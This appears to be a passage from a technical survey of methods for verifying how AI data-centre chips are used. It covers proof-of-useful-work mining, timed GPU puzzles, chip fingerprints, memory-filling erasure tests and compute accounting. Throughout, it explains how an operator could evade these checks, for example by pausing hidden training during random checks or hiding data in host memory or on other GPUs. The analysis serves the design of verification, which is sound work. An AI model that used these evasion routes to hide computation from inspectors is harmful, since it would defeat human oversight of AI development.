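Pass (2026), who was consulting for Pearl's developers at the time, models that economic argument in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*. A GPU can mine, sell inference, or do both at once with some loss of efficiency. With an illustrative loss factor of 1.3, a GPU that does both produces 77% as much inference as one that only sells inference, and 77% as many proofs as one that only mines. Together, that is 1.54 units of output for what one unit would otherwise cost. If the two percentages added up to less than 100%,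 nobody would combine the activities.

In the model, competition lowers the price of inference until a GPU that both runs inference and mines just covers its costs. Customers pay 77% of those costs, and mining covers the other 23%. A GPU that only mines earns 1.3 times as much PRL, but that covers just 30% of its costs, so its operator goes out of business.

This outcome holds while mining rewards are worth less than 30% of all spending on inference. Above that level, the rewards push the price of inference below its cost, and customers buy more inference. Pure mining reappears only when the rewards exceed 3.3 times the spending on inference.

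At 76 cents per PRL, Pearl paid miners about $1.6 million a day, or $600 million a year. Pass's illustration assumes an inference market of $30 billion a year, which would put the rewards at 2% of inference spending. At that level, the model predicts no pure mining. But Basu found a popular program that apparently did only pure mining, and estimated that at 76 cents per PRL, mining income slightly exceeded the cost of renting all the GPUs.

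The most likely explanation is that miners struggle to find customers for inference, a difficulty that Pass mentions but leaves out of the model. Finding customers takes infrastructure, a reputation and a way to reach buyers. Someone with a few gaming cards at home has none of these but can start mining random matrices in minutes. Technical limits add to the problem. Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026), an AI-written news item from November 24, reports that the live protocol still handled only integers, which excludes most training.

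Pass also answers an older objection to useful mining, that customers would in effect pay an attacker to take over the network. In the model, prices adjust so that useful work offsets only part of the cost, and a majority attack costs half the block reward, as in Bitcoin. The calculation assumes that a successful attack makes the attacker's rewards worthless.

### Mining by answering questions

One way to stop provers from choosing easy or pointless inputs is to let someone else supply them. *SEDULity* (2025) describes a blockchain in which a customer submits matrices after adding low-rank noise to hide their contents from the miner, then removes the noise from the result. The algebra is the same as in Komargodski and colleagues' scheme, but here the customer controls the noise.

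*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, October 2026) proposed extending the idea from single products to whole AI models. Users send questions to a common pool. Miners pick questions at random, answer them with a public model, and hash each answer to see whether it wins.

A miner could submit questions whose answers it already knows. To prevent this, the protocol gives the model fresh random numbers for every question, and these numbers affect each stage of the calculation. The random numbers for one question depend on the hash of the previous answer, so a miner can't rearrange its answers to get more tickets. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the miner ran the model correctly, and encryption keeps the answer private.

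The protocol's security depends on what Wong and colleagues call computational independence. This means no amount of earlier work on other questions, or on the same question with different random numbers, gives a substantial shortcut. They argue mathematically that this holds for diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step and adding new random noise along the way.

Wong and colleagues have only experiments for language models. They slightly perturbed the numbers that represent the input text in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Two runs on the same text then gave different output after five tokens, or word fragments, more than 99% of the time. So a miner can't simply reuse an old answer, but this doesn't rule out reusing part of the earlier calculation, and they leave a proof as an open problem. They tested the blockchain itself only in simulation.

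Even this design cannot establish that anyone wanted the answers. *Proof of Demand Is Not Proof of Work* (Demirel, 2026) distinguishes between proof that the work took place, proof that it belonged to a particular job, and proof that the job met a real outside demand. Payment doesn't prove outside demand, because if the customer and the miner belong to the same group, the fee costs the group nothing. A state that operates a data centre could likewise set up a company to order computations from it.

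### What an inspector could use

The scheme's main advantage, that the computing is useful, is also a serious drawback for an inspector. A chip that spends 90% of its capacity on random puzzles has at most 10% left for training a model, but a chip that proves the same amount of useful work might be spending the entire 90% on a forbidden training run. The inspector could not tell its valid proofs from those produced by a permitted service or by multiplying random numbers, because the proofs certify only that the multiplications were done.

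The proofs therefore cannot replace puzzles for keeping a chip from doing anything else. They could show that a chip performed a certain amount of matrix multiplication while doing paid work, as long as the conjecture holds and the work consists of large integer matrix products. That might be enough for an inspector who wants to know that a cluster is computing and not merely switched on.

The commitments may be more useful than the count. The prover has to commit to the contents of A and B before it knows which tickets will win. An inspector could pick some of the committed matrices at random and ask the operator to show where they occur in the declared computation. The operator could not do this for matrices of random numbers or matrices from a secret training run. The inspector would still need a way to identify the declared computation, and the operator would have to reveal some of its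 data or prove the match without revealing it.

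## Measuring a GPU with timed challenges

A GPU takes longer to solve a puzzle if it is also running a language model. A verifier that knows how long the puzzle takes on an otherwise idle chip can treat extra time as evidence of other work. Suppose a puzzle normally takes 10 seconds but takes 12.5 during a check. If the other work competed for the same part of the chip, it took up 20% of that part's time (1 − 10/12.5).

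Monfared and colleagues tested this idea on real GPUs in February 2026. They distinguish four settings by what the verifier can trust:

- Neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy.
- A protected part of the host's processor is trustworthy, but the GPU is not.
- Both run in the manufacturer's protected mode, such as NVIDIA's Confidential Computing.
- The whole host is trustworthy, perhaps because it is sealed against tampering, but the GPU is not.

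A trustworthy host can create the challenges and record the times on site. The protected mode keeps the work confidential but does not account for how much of the GPU the work uses. Monfared and colleagues focus on the hardest setting, where the verifier can trust nothing, but none of their computing experiments includes a prover that tries to cheat. Their results therefore describe ordinary competition between programs.

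### The measuring loop

The method repeats the same round many times:

1. The verifier creates a batch of puzzles from fresh random numbers, starts a timer and sends the batch.
2. The GPU solves the puzzles and returns a single hash of all the answers.
3. The verifier stops the timer, subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay and checks the reply.
4. If the reply is valid, the verifier adds the time to a running total. It then waits for the next round.
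5. After a set number of rounds, the verifier divides the total by the number of valid replies. The chip passes if this average is within a threshold.

The threshold is one divided by the lowest acceptable rate, so if the verifier requires at least one round every two seconds, the average must not exceed two seconds. With hash puzzles, a chip working at exactly the lowest acceptable rate would fail about half the time through bad luck, so the verifier must set that rate below an honest chip's normal speed or add an allowance for luck.

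As written, the loop leaves invalid replies out of the average. A prover could therefore ignore nine out of ten rounds, train a model in the meantime, and still pass based on the rounds it answered. To prevent this, a verifier would have to count every missing or wrong reply as a failure.

Returning one hash keeps the reply short, but the verifier must already know the answers to check the hash. For repeated squaring, the verifier can compute the answers quickly if it chose N and kept N's factors secret. For hash searches and matrix lotteries, the prover must also send the winning answers.

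### Memory-hard hashing

One probe is a search with Argon2id, a mixture of the two Argon2 variants described earlier. Each attempt fills 1 MiB, so the search loads the GPU's memory as well as its general-purpose cores. Monfared and colleagues ran it on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018 with 16 GB of memory. They collected 300 solutions with the GPU otherwise idle, 300 alongside a language model using about 2 GB, and 300 alongside one using about 9 GB. The smaller model delayed the solutions moderately, and the larger one delayed them more.

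Even with no real difference in speed, chance would make two averages of 300 solving times differ by more than 16% about one time in twenty, so only larger delays can be clearly distinguished from luck. The larger model also takes up more memory and does more arithmetic for each token, and the experiment does not show which of the two caused the extra delay.

The paper's list of parameters gives the difficulty as an average of 2²⁴ attempts per solution, but the captions of its results give 2¹³, about 2,000 times fewer. The lower figure is far more plausible. Each attempt writes 1 MiB and reads about as much back, and a T4 can move roughly 300 GB per second, so it can make at most about 140,000 attempts per second. At that rate, the 1,000 solutions in one experiment would have taken at least 32 hours with 2²⁴ attempts each, but could have taken as little as a minute with 2¹³.

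### Many delay functions at once

Another probe uses repeated squaring. Because a single chain of squarings occupies only a tiny part of a GPU, Monfared and colleagues ran 256 independent chains in parallel. They found that total speed rises quickly with the number of chains, then levels off as the general-purpose cores fill up. A verifier should use more chains than it takes to reach that point, since with fewer the chip has unused cores that could do other work.

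Every chain has a fixed number of steps, so the solving time doesn't depend on luck. On the T4, squaring times varied much less than hash search times and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. A single round of squaring therefore gives a verifier much more information than a single hash solution.

Language models delayed these answers too, by an amount that depended on how heavily each model used the general-purpose cores, which do the squaring. The paper gives the number of chains in this test as 256 in one place and 128 in another. On a full chip, twice as many chains take about twice as long, so anyone setting a threshold from the published times would need to know which number is right.

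Running many chains also gives up much of the protection of sequential work. Extra processors hardly speed up a single chain, but an operator can send half of the 256 chains to a second GPU and, if the first GPU was full, finish the batch in about half the time.

### Matrix puzzles

The probe most relevant to AI is the matrix lottery described earlier. Monfared and colleagues ran it with 32,768 × 32,768 matrices on an H100 while the GPU was also running language models of several sizes. Larger models delayed the lottery more, and the models that made the heaviest use of the tensor cores caused the longest delays.

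The difficulty is again unclear. The caption gives it as 10, which by the paper's formula means one product in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, is a solution. At 14 products per second, an H100 would then take an average of 73 seconds to find each solution. If 10 instead means one product in ten, the average would be 0.7 seconds.

Monfared and colleagues argue that the matrix puzzle measures activity on the tensor cores separately from that on the general-purpose cores. The separation can only be partial, because both kinds of core share the GPU's memory bandwidth and power supply. A verifier might learn more by comparing the matrix puzzle with the squaring. If the matrix puzzle slows down much more, the other work on the GPU is probably matrix multiplication. The experiments did not test whether this comparison is reliable.

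### Testing all the time

To measure the overhead, Monfared and colleagues ran each probe for ten minutes on a GPU that was also running a language model. All three computing probes increased power draw, used memory and noticeably reduced the number of tokens the model produced per second. Some slowdown is unavoidable because the puzzle can detect other work only by competing with it for the GPU's resources. On idle chips, the main cost is electricity. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so keeping ten thousand of them busy with puzzles could take seven megawatts.

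Occasional checks at random times would take up much less of the GPU's time, but a prover could evade them by pausing its other work. A program can usually stop sending calculations to a GPU within a fraction of a second, answer the challenge at full speed, and then resume. If a 10-second check came every two minutes on average, a hidden training run would lose only about 8% of its time. Monfared and colleagues prefer a memory test for random checks, because moving tens of gigabytes out of the GPU's memory takes longer than pausing a calculation.

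Even continuous puzzles may fail to reveal other work if they don't fill the chip. NVIDIA's software lets a programmer give one task priority over another, so a prover could prioritize the puzzle to avoid delaying it and run a hidden model on whatever capacity is left. None of the experiments gave the puzzle priority in this way.

### SAGE and its precise timing

In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) had already built a timed test that fills almost an entire GPU. They wanted to establish trusted execution, the assurance that a GPU runs a given program unaltered even if an attacker controls the machine's other software.

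In one system, a small program on NVIDIA's A100 computes a checksum of its own code, starting from a random challenge. If an attacker alters the program, either the checksum is wrong or the extra instructions make it late. If the correct checksum arrives on time, the program and the verifier agree on a secret key, and the program starts the user's calculation.

An attacker could hide instructions in any spare capacity, so Ivanov and colleagues wrote the central loop directly in the GPU's machine code. The loop uses all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors (groups of cores) and reached 99% of peak speed. It took an average of 0.4941 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds, which an unaltered program would exceed about once in 200 runs.

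They then simulated an attack by adding a single no-op instruction to a loop of 428 instructions. The fastest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit, so the test detected a slowdown of less than 1%. Detecting a slowdown that small with a hash lottery would take more than 100,000 solutions.

That version lacks an important protection, however. An attacker could run an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum of the untouched original. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, which made the GPU wait for new instructions and left a quarter of its capacity unused. Adding an inner loop restored full speed but made the answer very slow to check:

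| Version of the program | Share of peak speed | Time on the GPU | Time to check, AMD processor | Time to check, Intel processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 99% | 0.49 seconds | 22 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Self-modifying | 75% | 0.13 seconds | 10 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Self-modifying, with an inner loop | 100% | 12.4 seconds | 8.3 minutes | 39 minutes |

Checking takes so long because the verifier repeats the whole calculation on an ordinary processor. SAGE therefore lacks the quick check that defines a proof of work.

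The system's assumptions also limit its use for inspections. The verifier runs in a protected part of an Intel processor in the same machine, and the design assumes that the GPU's exact model and clock speed are known and that its hardware and firmware can be trusted. Ivanov and colleagues designed the system to protect a GPU's owner from remote attackers. In an inspection, the data centre's operator is that owner, and could raise the clock speed, swap the card for a faster one or physically attack the Intel processor.

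Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that SAGE checks a GPU program when it is loaded but guarantees little about what happens afterward. An attacker could exploit a bug to make an unaltered program run its instructions in a harmful order. Their system, developed mainly at NVIDIA, records the path a program takes on both the CPU and the GPU and compares it with the permitted paths. But it trusts the operating system and the drivers, which a data centre's operator controls.

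In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) describe earlier timed checks for ordinary processors as largely heuristic, because nobody had proved how much extra work an attacker could hide. Their test builds on a mathematical lower limit on the time and memory needed to produce a correct answer. It checked 192 KB of memory on a small ARM board in about ten seconds. An H100 has about 400,000 times as much memory, and nobody appears to have adapted the method to GPUs.

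### Fingerprints from rounding errors

Precise timing does not show which machine sent the answer. Monfared and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the GPU model, based on rounding errors, to rule out other types of GPU. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) credits Schlögl and colleagues with first identifying such fingerprints. They looked for images on the boundary between two categories, which an AI model might label as a cat on one machine and a dog on another. In remote tests on a standard set of images, their method succeeded only 28% of the time.

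Monfared and colleagues use a simpler method from *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024). A program passes copies of one input through three layers of matrix multiplication, in batches of different sizes. Every copy would give the same output with exact arithmetic, but on a GPU the outputs differ slightly because the software picks its kernel by batch size. The program adds up the differences for each batch and hashes the results.

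Clifford and colleagues got the same fingerprint from different GPUs of the same model, provided the software versions matched. A verifier cannot use rounding to tell two working H100s apart, because their circuits follow the same rules and the software adds numbers in the same order on both. Small manufacturing differences can affect a chip's speed and power draw, but they don't change the result of an addition.

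The results that Monfared and colleagues cite contradict their claim that the fingerprint uniquely identifies a GPU model. With the same software, NVIDIA's A40 and RTX 3090 Ti share a fingerprint, as do the RTX 6000 Ada and the L40S. The cards in each pair have the same number of active multiprocessors, which probably leads the software to choose the same kernels. The fingerprint of one H100 variant also changed with the software version. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes such differences to both the GPU and the software that runs a language model. A verifier would therefore have to specify the software exactly.

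The fingerprint is also easy to copy. Because the input is fixed, an operator could record the result once on an H100 and give it to any other machine. Fresh inputs would prevent this, but a simulator like the one by Badash and colleagues might still slowly reproduce the rounding on an ordinary processor. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the fingerprint does not securely tie an answer to a type of GPU.

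They also accept that an identical GPU could answer in place of the one under test, which would be a serious gap in a data centre with ten thousand H100s.

### Telling individual chips apart

To distinguish chips of the same model, a verifier needs to measure the small differences that arise in manufacturing. Results have varied widely. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), the best method identified the right machine 93.5% of the time in one set of computers, compared with 10% for guessing. In a set with a different generation of hardware, it was right 32.7% of the time, compared with 4%.

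In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) got better results with data-centre chips. In their test, threads on different parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A random seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so an operator can't reuse an old result. Among 24 H200s, a single run of about three seconds identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

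Tee and Happel note that they have not tested the method on large numbers of chips, at different temperatures or over a chip's lifetime. They also have not ruled out that an operator could simulate a chip or speed up the test.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern stayed almost constant during six hours at full load and differed clearly between a V100, an H200 and a B200. It also distinguished two chips perfectly, but they were different products, so the experiment does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model.

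A reliable fingerprint would show that the right chip was present, but not that it solved the puzzle. The operator could run the fingerprint test on the registered chip and solve the matrix puzzle on another, unless the verifier found a way to make one calculation depend on the other.

### Idle chips and working chips

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not cryptographic proof. They show that the times shift when a language model runs on the same GPU, but they do not set thresholds for particular hardware or measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss hidden work. GPUs also slow down when they overheat or reach a power limit, so a clear delay does not always mean that other work is running.

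The method works best for chips that are supposed to be idle. The verifier can measure in advance how long a challenge normally takes to solve, and any substantial delay needs to be explained, whatever other work the chip was doing.

When a chip is allowed to do some work, a delay in solving the puzzle shows at most how much other work the chip was doing, because a permitted chatbot and a forbidden training run can slow the puzzle equally. Suppose the permitted service uses between 20% and 60% of a chip, depending on demand. When demand is low, a hidden job could use another 40% and total use would still be within the normal range. To detect the hidden job, the verifier would need a trustworthy record of demand at that moment.

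The delays also reveal how busy the permitted service is, which the operator may want to keep confidential. Monfared and colleagues suggest that random delays or added noise could hide this information. Either would also make a small hidden job harder for the verifier to notice.

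## Filling memory so that nothing else fits

A chip has to hold an AI model in memory to train or run it. If a verifier fills the chip's memory with random data, and the data is still there at every check, the chip has no room for a model. This method can leave the chip's cores idle, whereas the computing probes in the previous section try to use up its computing capacity.

### Proofs of erasure and proofs of space

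*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to clear malware from sensors and other small devices without trusting any software an attacker could have changed. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory, and the device stores them and sends them back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns every bit must have overwritten everything else in that memory, including any malware.

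This argument relies on physical assumptions, not on assumptions about how hard anything is to compute. The verifier must know the size of the memory, the attacker must not have changed the hardware, and the device must get no outside help during the test. With AI chips, the verifier may not know even the memory size. If an operator declared an H100 with 80 GB but installed an H200, a later chip with 141 GB, the verifier would leave 61 GB unfilled.

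*Proofs of Space* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2013) proposed a similar idea as an alternative to proof of work. Anyone who requests a service sets aside disk space instead of doing computation. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* relates proofs of secure erasure and proofs of space to memory-hard functions. A proof of secure erasure is mostly equivalent to such a function, and a proof of space adds a way to check the answer with little computation.

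Proofs of space can also tolerate more cheating than erasure protocols can. A proof of space still works if a cheat uses somewhat less disk than required, but malware could survive in a small area of memory that an erasure missed. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) surveys erasure protocols, including one whose formal security proof guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. An inspector of AI chips needs checks that are efficient enough to run on thousands of chips and that leave too little memory unerased to hold a model.

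Gil-Pons and colleagues also ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers. The one with the most memory had 440 KB, and an H100 has about 180,000 times as much. Slow devices took several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting.

### Asking for random pieces

The verifier doesn't need to read everything back. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, have it ask for random pieces instead. For a chip under continuing inspection, the procedure would be:

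1. The verifier fills the chip's memory with random data, divided into numbered blocks.
2. At a time the operator cannot predict, it picks a block number at random and sends it.
3. The chip looks up the block and returns it.
4. The verifier rejects the answer if it is wrong or late.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers.

Suppose the operator has deleted 5% of the data to make room for something else. Each query has a 95% chance of landing on a block that is still there, so the probability that 60 queries all miss the deleted data is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If only 1% is deleted, detecting it with the same confidence takes about 300 queries.

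Bursuc and colleagues prove a slightly weaker guarantee, which holds however the cheat encodes what it keeps. With m blocks of w bits each and r queries, a cheat whose gap is k blocks passes with probability of at most about

(1 − k/m + 1/w)ʳ + m²/2ʷ.

For 60 GB in blocks of 256 bits, m is about 1.9 billion and the last term is negligible. The 1/w term weakens the bound on each query by 0.4 percentage points, so the chance that 60 queries miss a 5% gap is at most 5.9%. The proof also covers a cheat that rearranges the stored data between queries. Because each query is independent of the earlier ones, rearranging the data is no better than choosing the best contents once and keeping them.

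The verifier can spread its queries over a whole site. If every chip has deleted 5% of its data, 60 queries spread across all the chips work as well as 60 queries to one chip. If only a tenth of the chips have each deleted 5%, then 0.5% of the site's data is missing and the verifier needs about 600 queries.

### What the verifier has to keep

In the simplest version, the verifier keeps a copy of everything it sends. Each chip needs its own data, just as it needs its own hash puzzle, so ten thousand chips with 60 gigabytes each require 600 terabytes. The verifier could instead generate the data with a cipher and a secret key, keep only the key, and regenerate any block it asks for. But it would still have to send all 600 terabytes, which would take more than three hours over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

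Giving the chips the key would avoid the traffic but invalidate the test, because a chip with the key could delete the data and regenerate each block on request.

Bursuc and colleagues solve this with a labelled graph like Blocki and Smearsoll's. The verifier sends a short seed, and the chip computes the labels from it and keeps only those that are slow to recompute. If the chip has deleted many of these, it must compute a long chain of hashes to recover a missing one, so its answer arrives late. The chip can build the graph in place, overwriting labels it no longer needs, so the program takes up little memory of its own.

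The extra labels take a lot of hashing. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey of Amodo Design, which develops verification tools for AI hardware, reports tests of the method. A single graph that fills 130 GiB with 32-byte labels keeps 4.4 billion of them but requires 9.1 trillion hashes, which takes 61 hours at the 40.9 million hashes per second measured on a server processor.

Splitting the memory into pieces with a separate graph for each cuts the time sharply, because each chain only has to take longer to compute than the deadline allows. samdorey allows one millisecond for an answer, in which the processor can compute 40,900 hashes. The number of labels in a graph must be a power of two, so each piece holds 65,536 labels, or 2 MiB, and its chain has the same number of hashes. The margin is thin, because an operator whose hardware computed the chain 1.6 times as fast could delete labels and still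 answer in time.

Small pieces also save the verifier work, because it recomputes only the pieces containing the blocks it asks about. By the post's scaling rule, the number of hashes per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the piece's size. One 2 MiB piece would take about 34 million hashes, or a little under a second at the measured speed. Sixty queries to each of ten thousand chips would take about six days at that speed. The verifier could split this work among many processors. It could also choose its queries and compute the answers before the test, as long as it keeps both secret.

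### The residency test on an H100

A query for a single block cannot show whether the block was in the chip's own HBM or in the host computer's memory, because fetching it from the host adds about a microsecond, far too little to notice over a network. Monfared and colleagues' residency test uses so much of the stored data that the slower link to the host causes a noticeable delay.

The verifier loads a large block of random data into the GPU's HBM. After a random wait of up to two minutes, it sends fresh random numbers. The GPU then runs many copies of Argon2id, mixing the stored data into each hashing step, and returns one hash of all the results. To check that hash, the verifier has to repeat the hashing with its own copy of the data.

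Monfared and colleagues ran the test on an H100 with 60 GB of challenge data and took 550 measurements, some with the data in HBM and others with it forced into the host's memory. Answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in host memory, so the two cases were trivial to tell apart. They could still tell them apart when the test ran remotely, and when the GPU accessed the data shortly beforehand to speed up its answer.

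The paper estimates the delay as the size of the data divided by the speed of the link to the host. An H100's link carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so 60 GB should take nearly a second. The measured gap is smaller, perhaps because each test reads only part of the data, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The comparison also covered only the cases where all or none of the data had been moved to the host. If the delay is proportional to the amount moved, moving only 5% would add about 17 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues did not test whether a delay that small would be detectable.

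They ran the test alongside language models of different sizes. Qwen2.5-72B was too large for the remaining memory, because its 72 billion parameters take up 36 GB even at four bits each, and the challenge data left only about 20 GB. Part of the challenge data spilled into host memory, and the answers came noticeably later than they did alongside smaller models. An operator could pass by keeping the challenge data in HBM and moving part of the model out, but the model would then produce text much more slowly.

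Between challenges, the test uses almost no electricity and barely slows the chip. Its main drawback is that it occupies 60 GB, three quarters of the chip's memory, which permitted programs cannot use.

Monfared and colleagues tested hiding data only in host memory. Another H100 connected by NVLink can supply data about seven times as fast as the host, which would cut the 350 milliseconds to around 50. That other H100 could also do the hashing and send back only the result. The verifier can make this harder by giving each chip different data and challenging them all at once, because an H100 with 80 GB has no room for a second set of 60 GB.

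### What fits in the remainder

A test that fills 60 GB of an H100's memory leaves about 20 GB free. In ordinary training, each parameter takes about 16 bytes. The weight and its gradient, which shows how to adjust it, take two bytes each, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. So 20 GB has room for about 1.25 billion parameters, which is a small model by current standards.

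But large training runs spread one model over many chips. Across 1,000 linked chips, 20 GB on each adds up to 20 terabytes, enough for 1.25 trillion parameters. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, so the largest model that fits would be smaller, but still far larger than one would infer from testing a single chip.

Filling more of each chip's memory reduces the free memory only in proportion, and what is left adds up across a site. When 95% of each chip's memory is full, 4 GB is free, which is enough for 250 million parameters on one chip, 250 billion across a thousand chips and 2.5 trillion across ten thousand. A run spread this thinly would spend much of its time passing data between chips, but it might still be worthwhile for an operator with months to spare. A verifier therefore has to limit the free memory across the whole site, which means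 allowing less on each chip at larger sites.

An operator might also gather the free space on one chip. Four sets of 60 GB come to 240 GB, exactly the capacity of three H100s, so three chips could hold the data for four and leave the fourth empty. The three would need to answer for the fourth without a noticeable delay. This is difficult, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Filling only the HBM slows hidden training but does not rule it out, because training software can keep much of a model in the server's ordinary memory, called host memory, and bring in parts as the chip needs them. A server with eight H100s often has two terabytes of host memory, enough for 125 billion parameters at 16 bytes each.

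### Memory exhaustion protocols

A verifier can keep memory full only on chips that are supposed to run nothing, or nothing large. A research note from December 2025, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, also considers chips that may run only one computation, such as answering questions with a known model. Its author calls the approach a memory exhaustion protocol and credits Luke Marks and Daniel Reuter with the idea. The author warns that the note probably contains major errors, and doubts that a software solution is needed when switching the chips off is simpler.

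The note first considers a prover that has a single memory and no time limits, and that must show it is computing nothing. The verifier fills the memory with random data and later asks for it back. This doesn't rule out all computation, because a program can use full memory as working space if it restores the original contents at the end. Theorists call this catalytic computation, after the chemicals that assist a reaction without being used up. The note therefore claims only that the prover can do no more than catalytic methods and a little free space allow. Its author thinks the catalytic part is probably of little practical use.

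The next version adds time limits and avoids sending so much data. The prover fills its memory with the results of a slow calculation, and the verifier sends frequent audits. A prover that has deleted too much of the data can't rebuild it before the next answer is due, and one that has kept the data is busy answering. For simplicity, the note assumes that rebuilding takes as long as the interval between audits. A real design would have to ensure this.

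A more realistic model adds a disk and a CPU, so the operator could store data outside the GPU or have the CPU answer the audits. The author thinks a protocol can probably prevent the first, but calls the second "fairly dicey" on an H100. The audits require dot products, each of which gives a single entry of a matrix product. A CPU can compute these fairly well, so the author suggests using matrix multiplication, in which the GPU has a larger advantage. The analysis leaves out links between GPUs, which give the operator its best hiding places in a real data centre.

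To run a permitted computation, the note proposes program obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can learn how it works. The memory would hold scrambled data that looks random. The obfuscated program would unscramble the data internally, perform one step of the permitted computation and scramble the result. The operator could run the program but could not separate the useful data from the filler, so it could not free any space for other work.

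This part is a conjecture, sketched only for the model without time limits. The sketch starts from an ideal form of obfuscation that cryptographers have proved impossible for programs in general, and the author hopes a weaker form will be enough. Known methods for the weaker form are so slow that nobody could run a language model this way today. The author suggests looking for a scheme that handles only the operations AI models need, such as matrix multiplication, because such a scheme might be practical.

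### Wiping memory between jobs

For chips in use, it is more practical to fill the memory briefly, check it, and then let normal work resume. This wipe cannot show what the chip does afterwards, but it destroys whatever a hidden job had stored in that memory. Anyone secretly training a trillion-parameter model would have to preserve about 16 terabytes of data through every wipe or start again.

Filling the fast memory of one NVIDIA GB200 compute tray, which holds four GPUs and two CPUs, would take 43 minutes, according to an estimate by samdorey. The estimate is scaled up from tests on smaller hardware and replaces an earlier one that left out part of the security requirement. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also gives tens of minutes for the fast memory of a whole pod of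 servers. The two estimates may not be independent, since the draft mentions Amodo's work on verification.

Disks take much longer to fill. Amodo's test drive was advertised to write at 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed to 70 to 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. Such drives write quickly only to a small part of their capacity. Filling one terabyte took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray would take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this.

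Some memory can't be wiped, because the wiping program needs it to run. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo's program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. samdorey expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on a large system, but has yet to work out how much the GPU's drivers need. One GiB per tray would still total about 2.7 terabytes for ten thousand GPUs, enough to hold nearly 170 billion parameters if the operator could use memory scattered across so many trays.

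The verifier also has to wipe everything at the same time. If it wiped one disk and then the next, the operator could move the hidden data between them. The same applies to trays that can exchange data unobserved, and even network switches have some memory.

This again requires Perito and Tsudik's condition that the device get no outside help. Bursuc and colleagues relax it by setting a deadline so short that a distant helper cannot answer in time. They considered small devices and faraway attackers, but in a data centre the helper may be in the next rack. Many servers can read each other's memory directly over the network in a few microseconds, and a one-millisecond deadline leaves time for a signal to reach a machine almost 100 kilometres away and return.

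Cankaya suggests treating all memory that the verifier cannot tell apart by response time as a single unit. The verifier then has to fill the whole unit or shrink it. Placing timing probes close to the memory would shrink it, but could require one per server. Unplugging the network cables during the wipe is simpler. In either case, the verifier has to know about every machine within reach, because one undeclared server with enough disk space could hold the hidden run's data until the wipe was over.

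## Adding up the capacity of a data centre

If a verifier knows how much computing a data centre's chips could have done in a month and can confirm how they spent most of that time, only the remainder could have gone to a secret training run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term that originally meant estimating how much computing a cloud customer had used. They extend it to comparing everything a prover's chips did, or could have done, with the uses the prover declared.

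*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, uses the same reasoning. Once the verifier has confirmed enough of the declared work, the cluster would not have had the time or spare capacity to do hidden work as well.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, roughly an H100's top speed in BF16, its peak capacity over that time is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 5% of this is unaccounted for, that is 360,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

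### Balancing the books

Subtracting the declared operations from the peak would overstate the spare capacity, because even busy chips rarely run at full speed. Their arithmetic units often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Baker and colleagues say that chips reach anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of peak speed, and that training commonly reaches around 50%. An honest run that used every chip all month at 50% would seem to leave half the capacity free.

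One of their three methods therefore counts time instead of operations. The other two estimate the work from power use and other physical measurements. To count time, the verifier assumes that the operator's programmers are good at their jobs and calculates

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation).

Suppose the operator spends 70% of the month's chip-hours training a declared model at 45% of peak speed, which comes to 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The verifier confirms the run but thinks that good programmers could have reached 47%, so it credits the operator with only 67% of the month. The chips are idle for another 28% and out of service for 2%. If the idle chips solve puzzles and the verifier credits all of that time, the account looks like this:

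| Entry | Chip-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Declared training run | 4,826,000 | 67% |
| Puzzles on idle chips | 2,016,000 | 28% |
| Unaccounted for | 358,000 | 5% |

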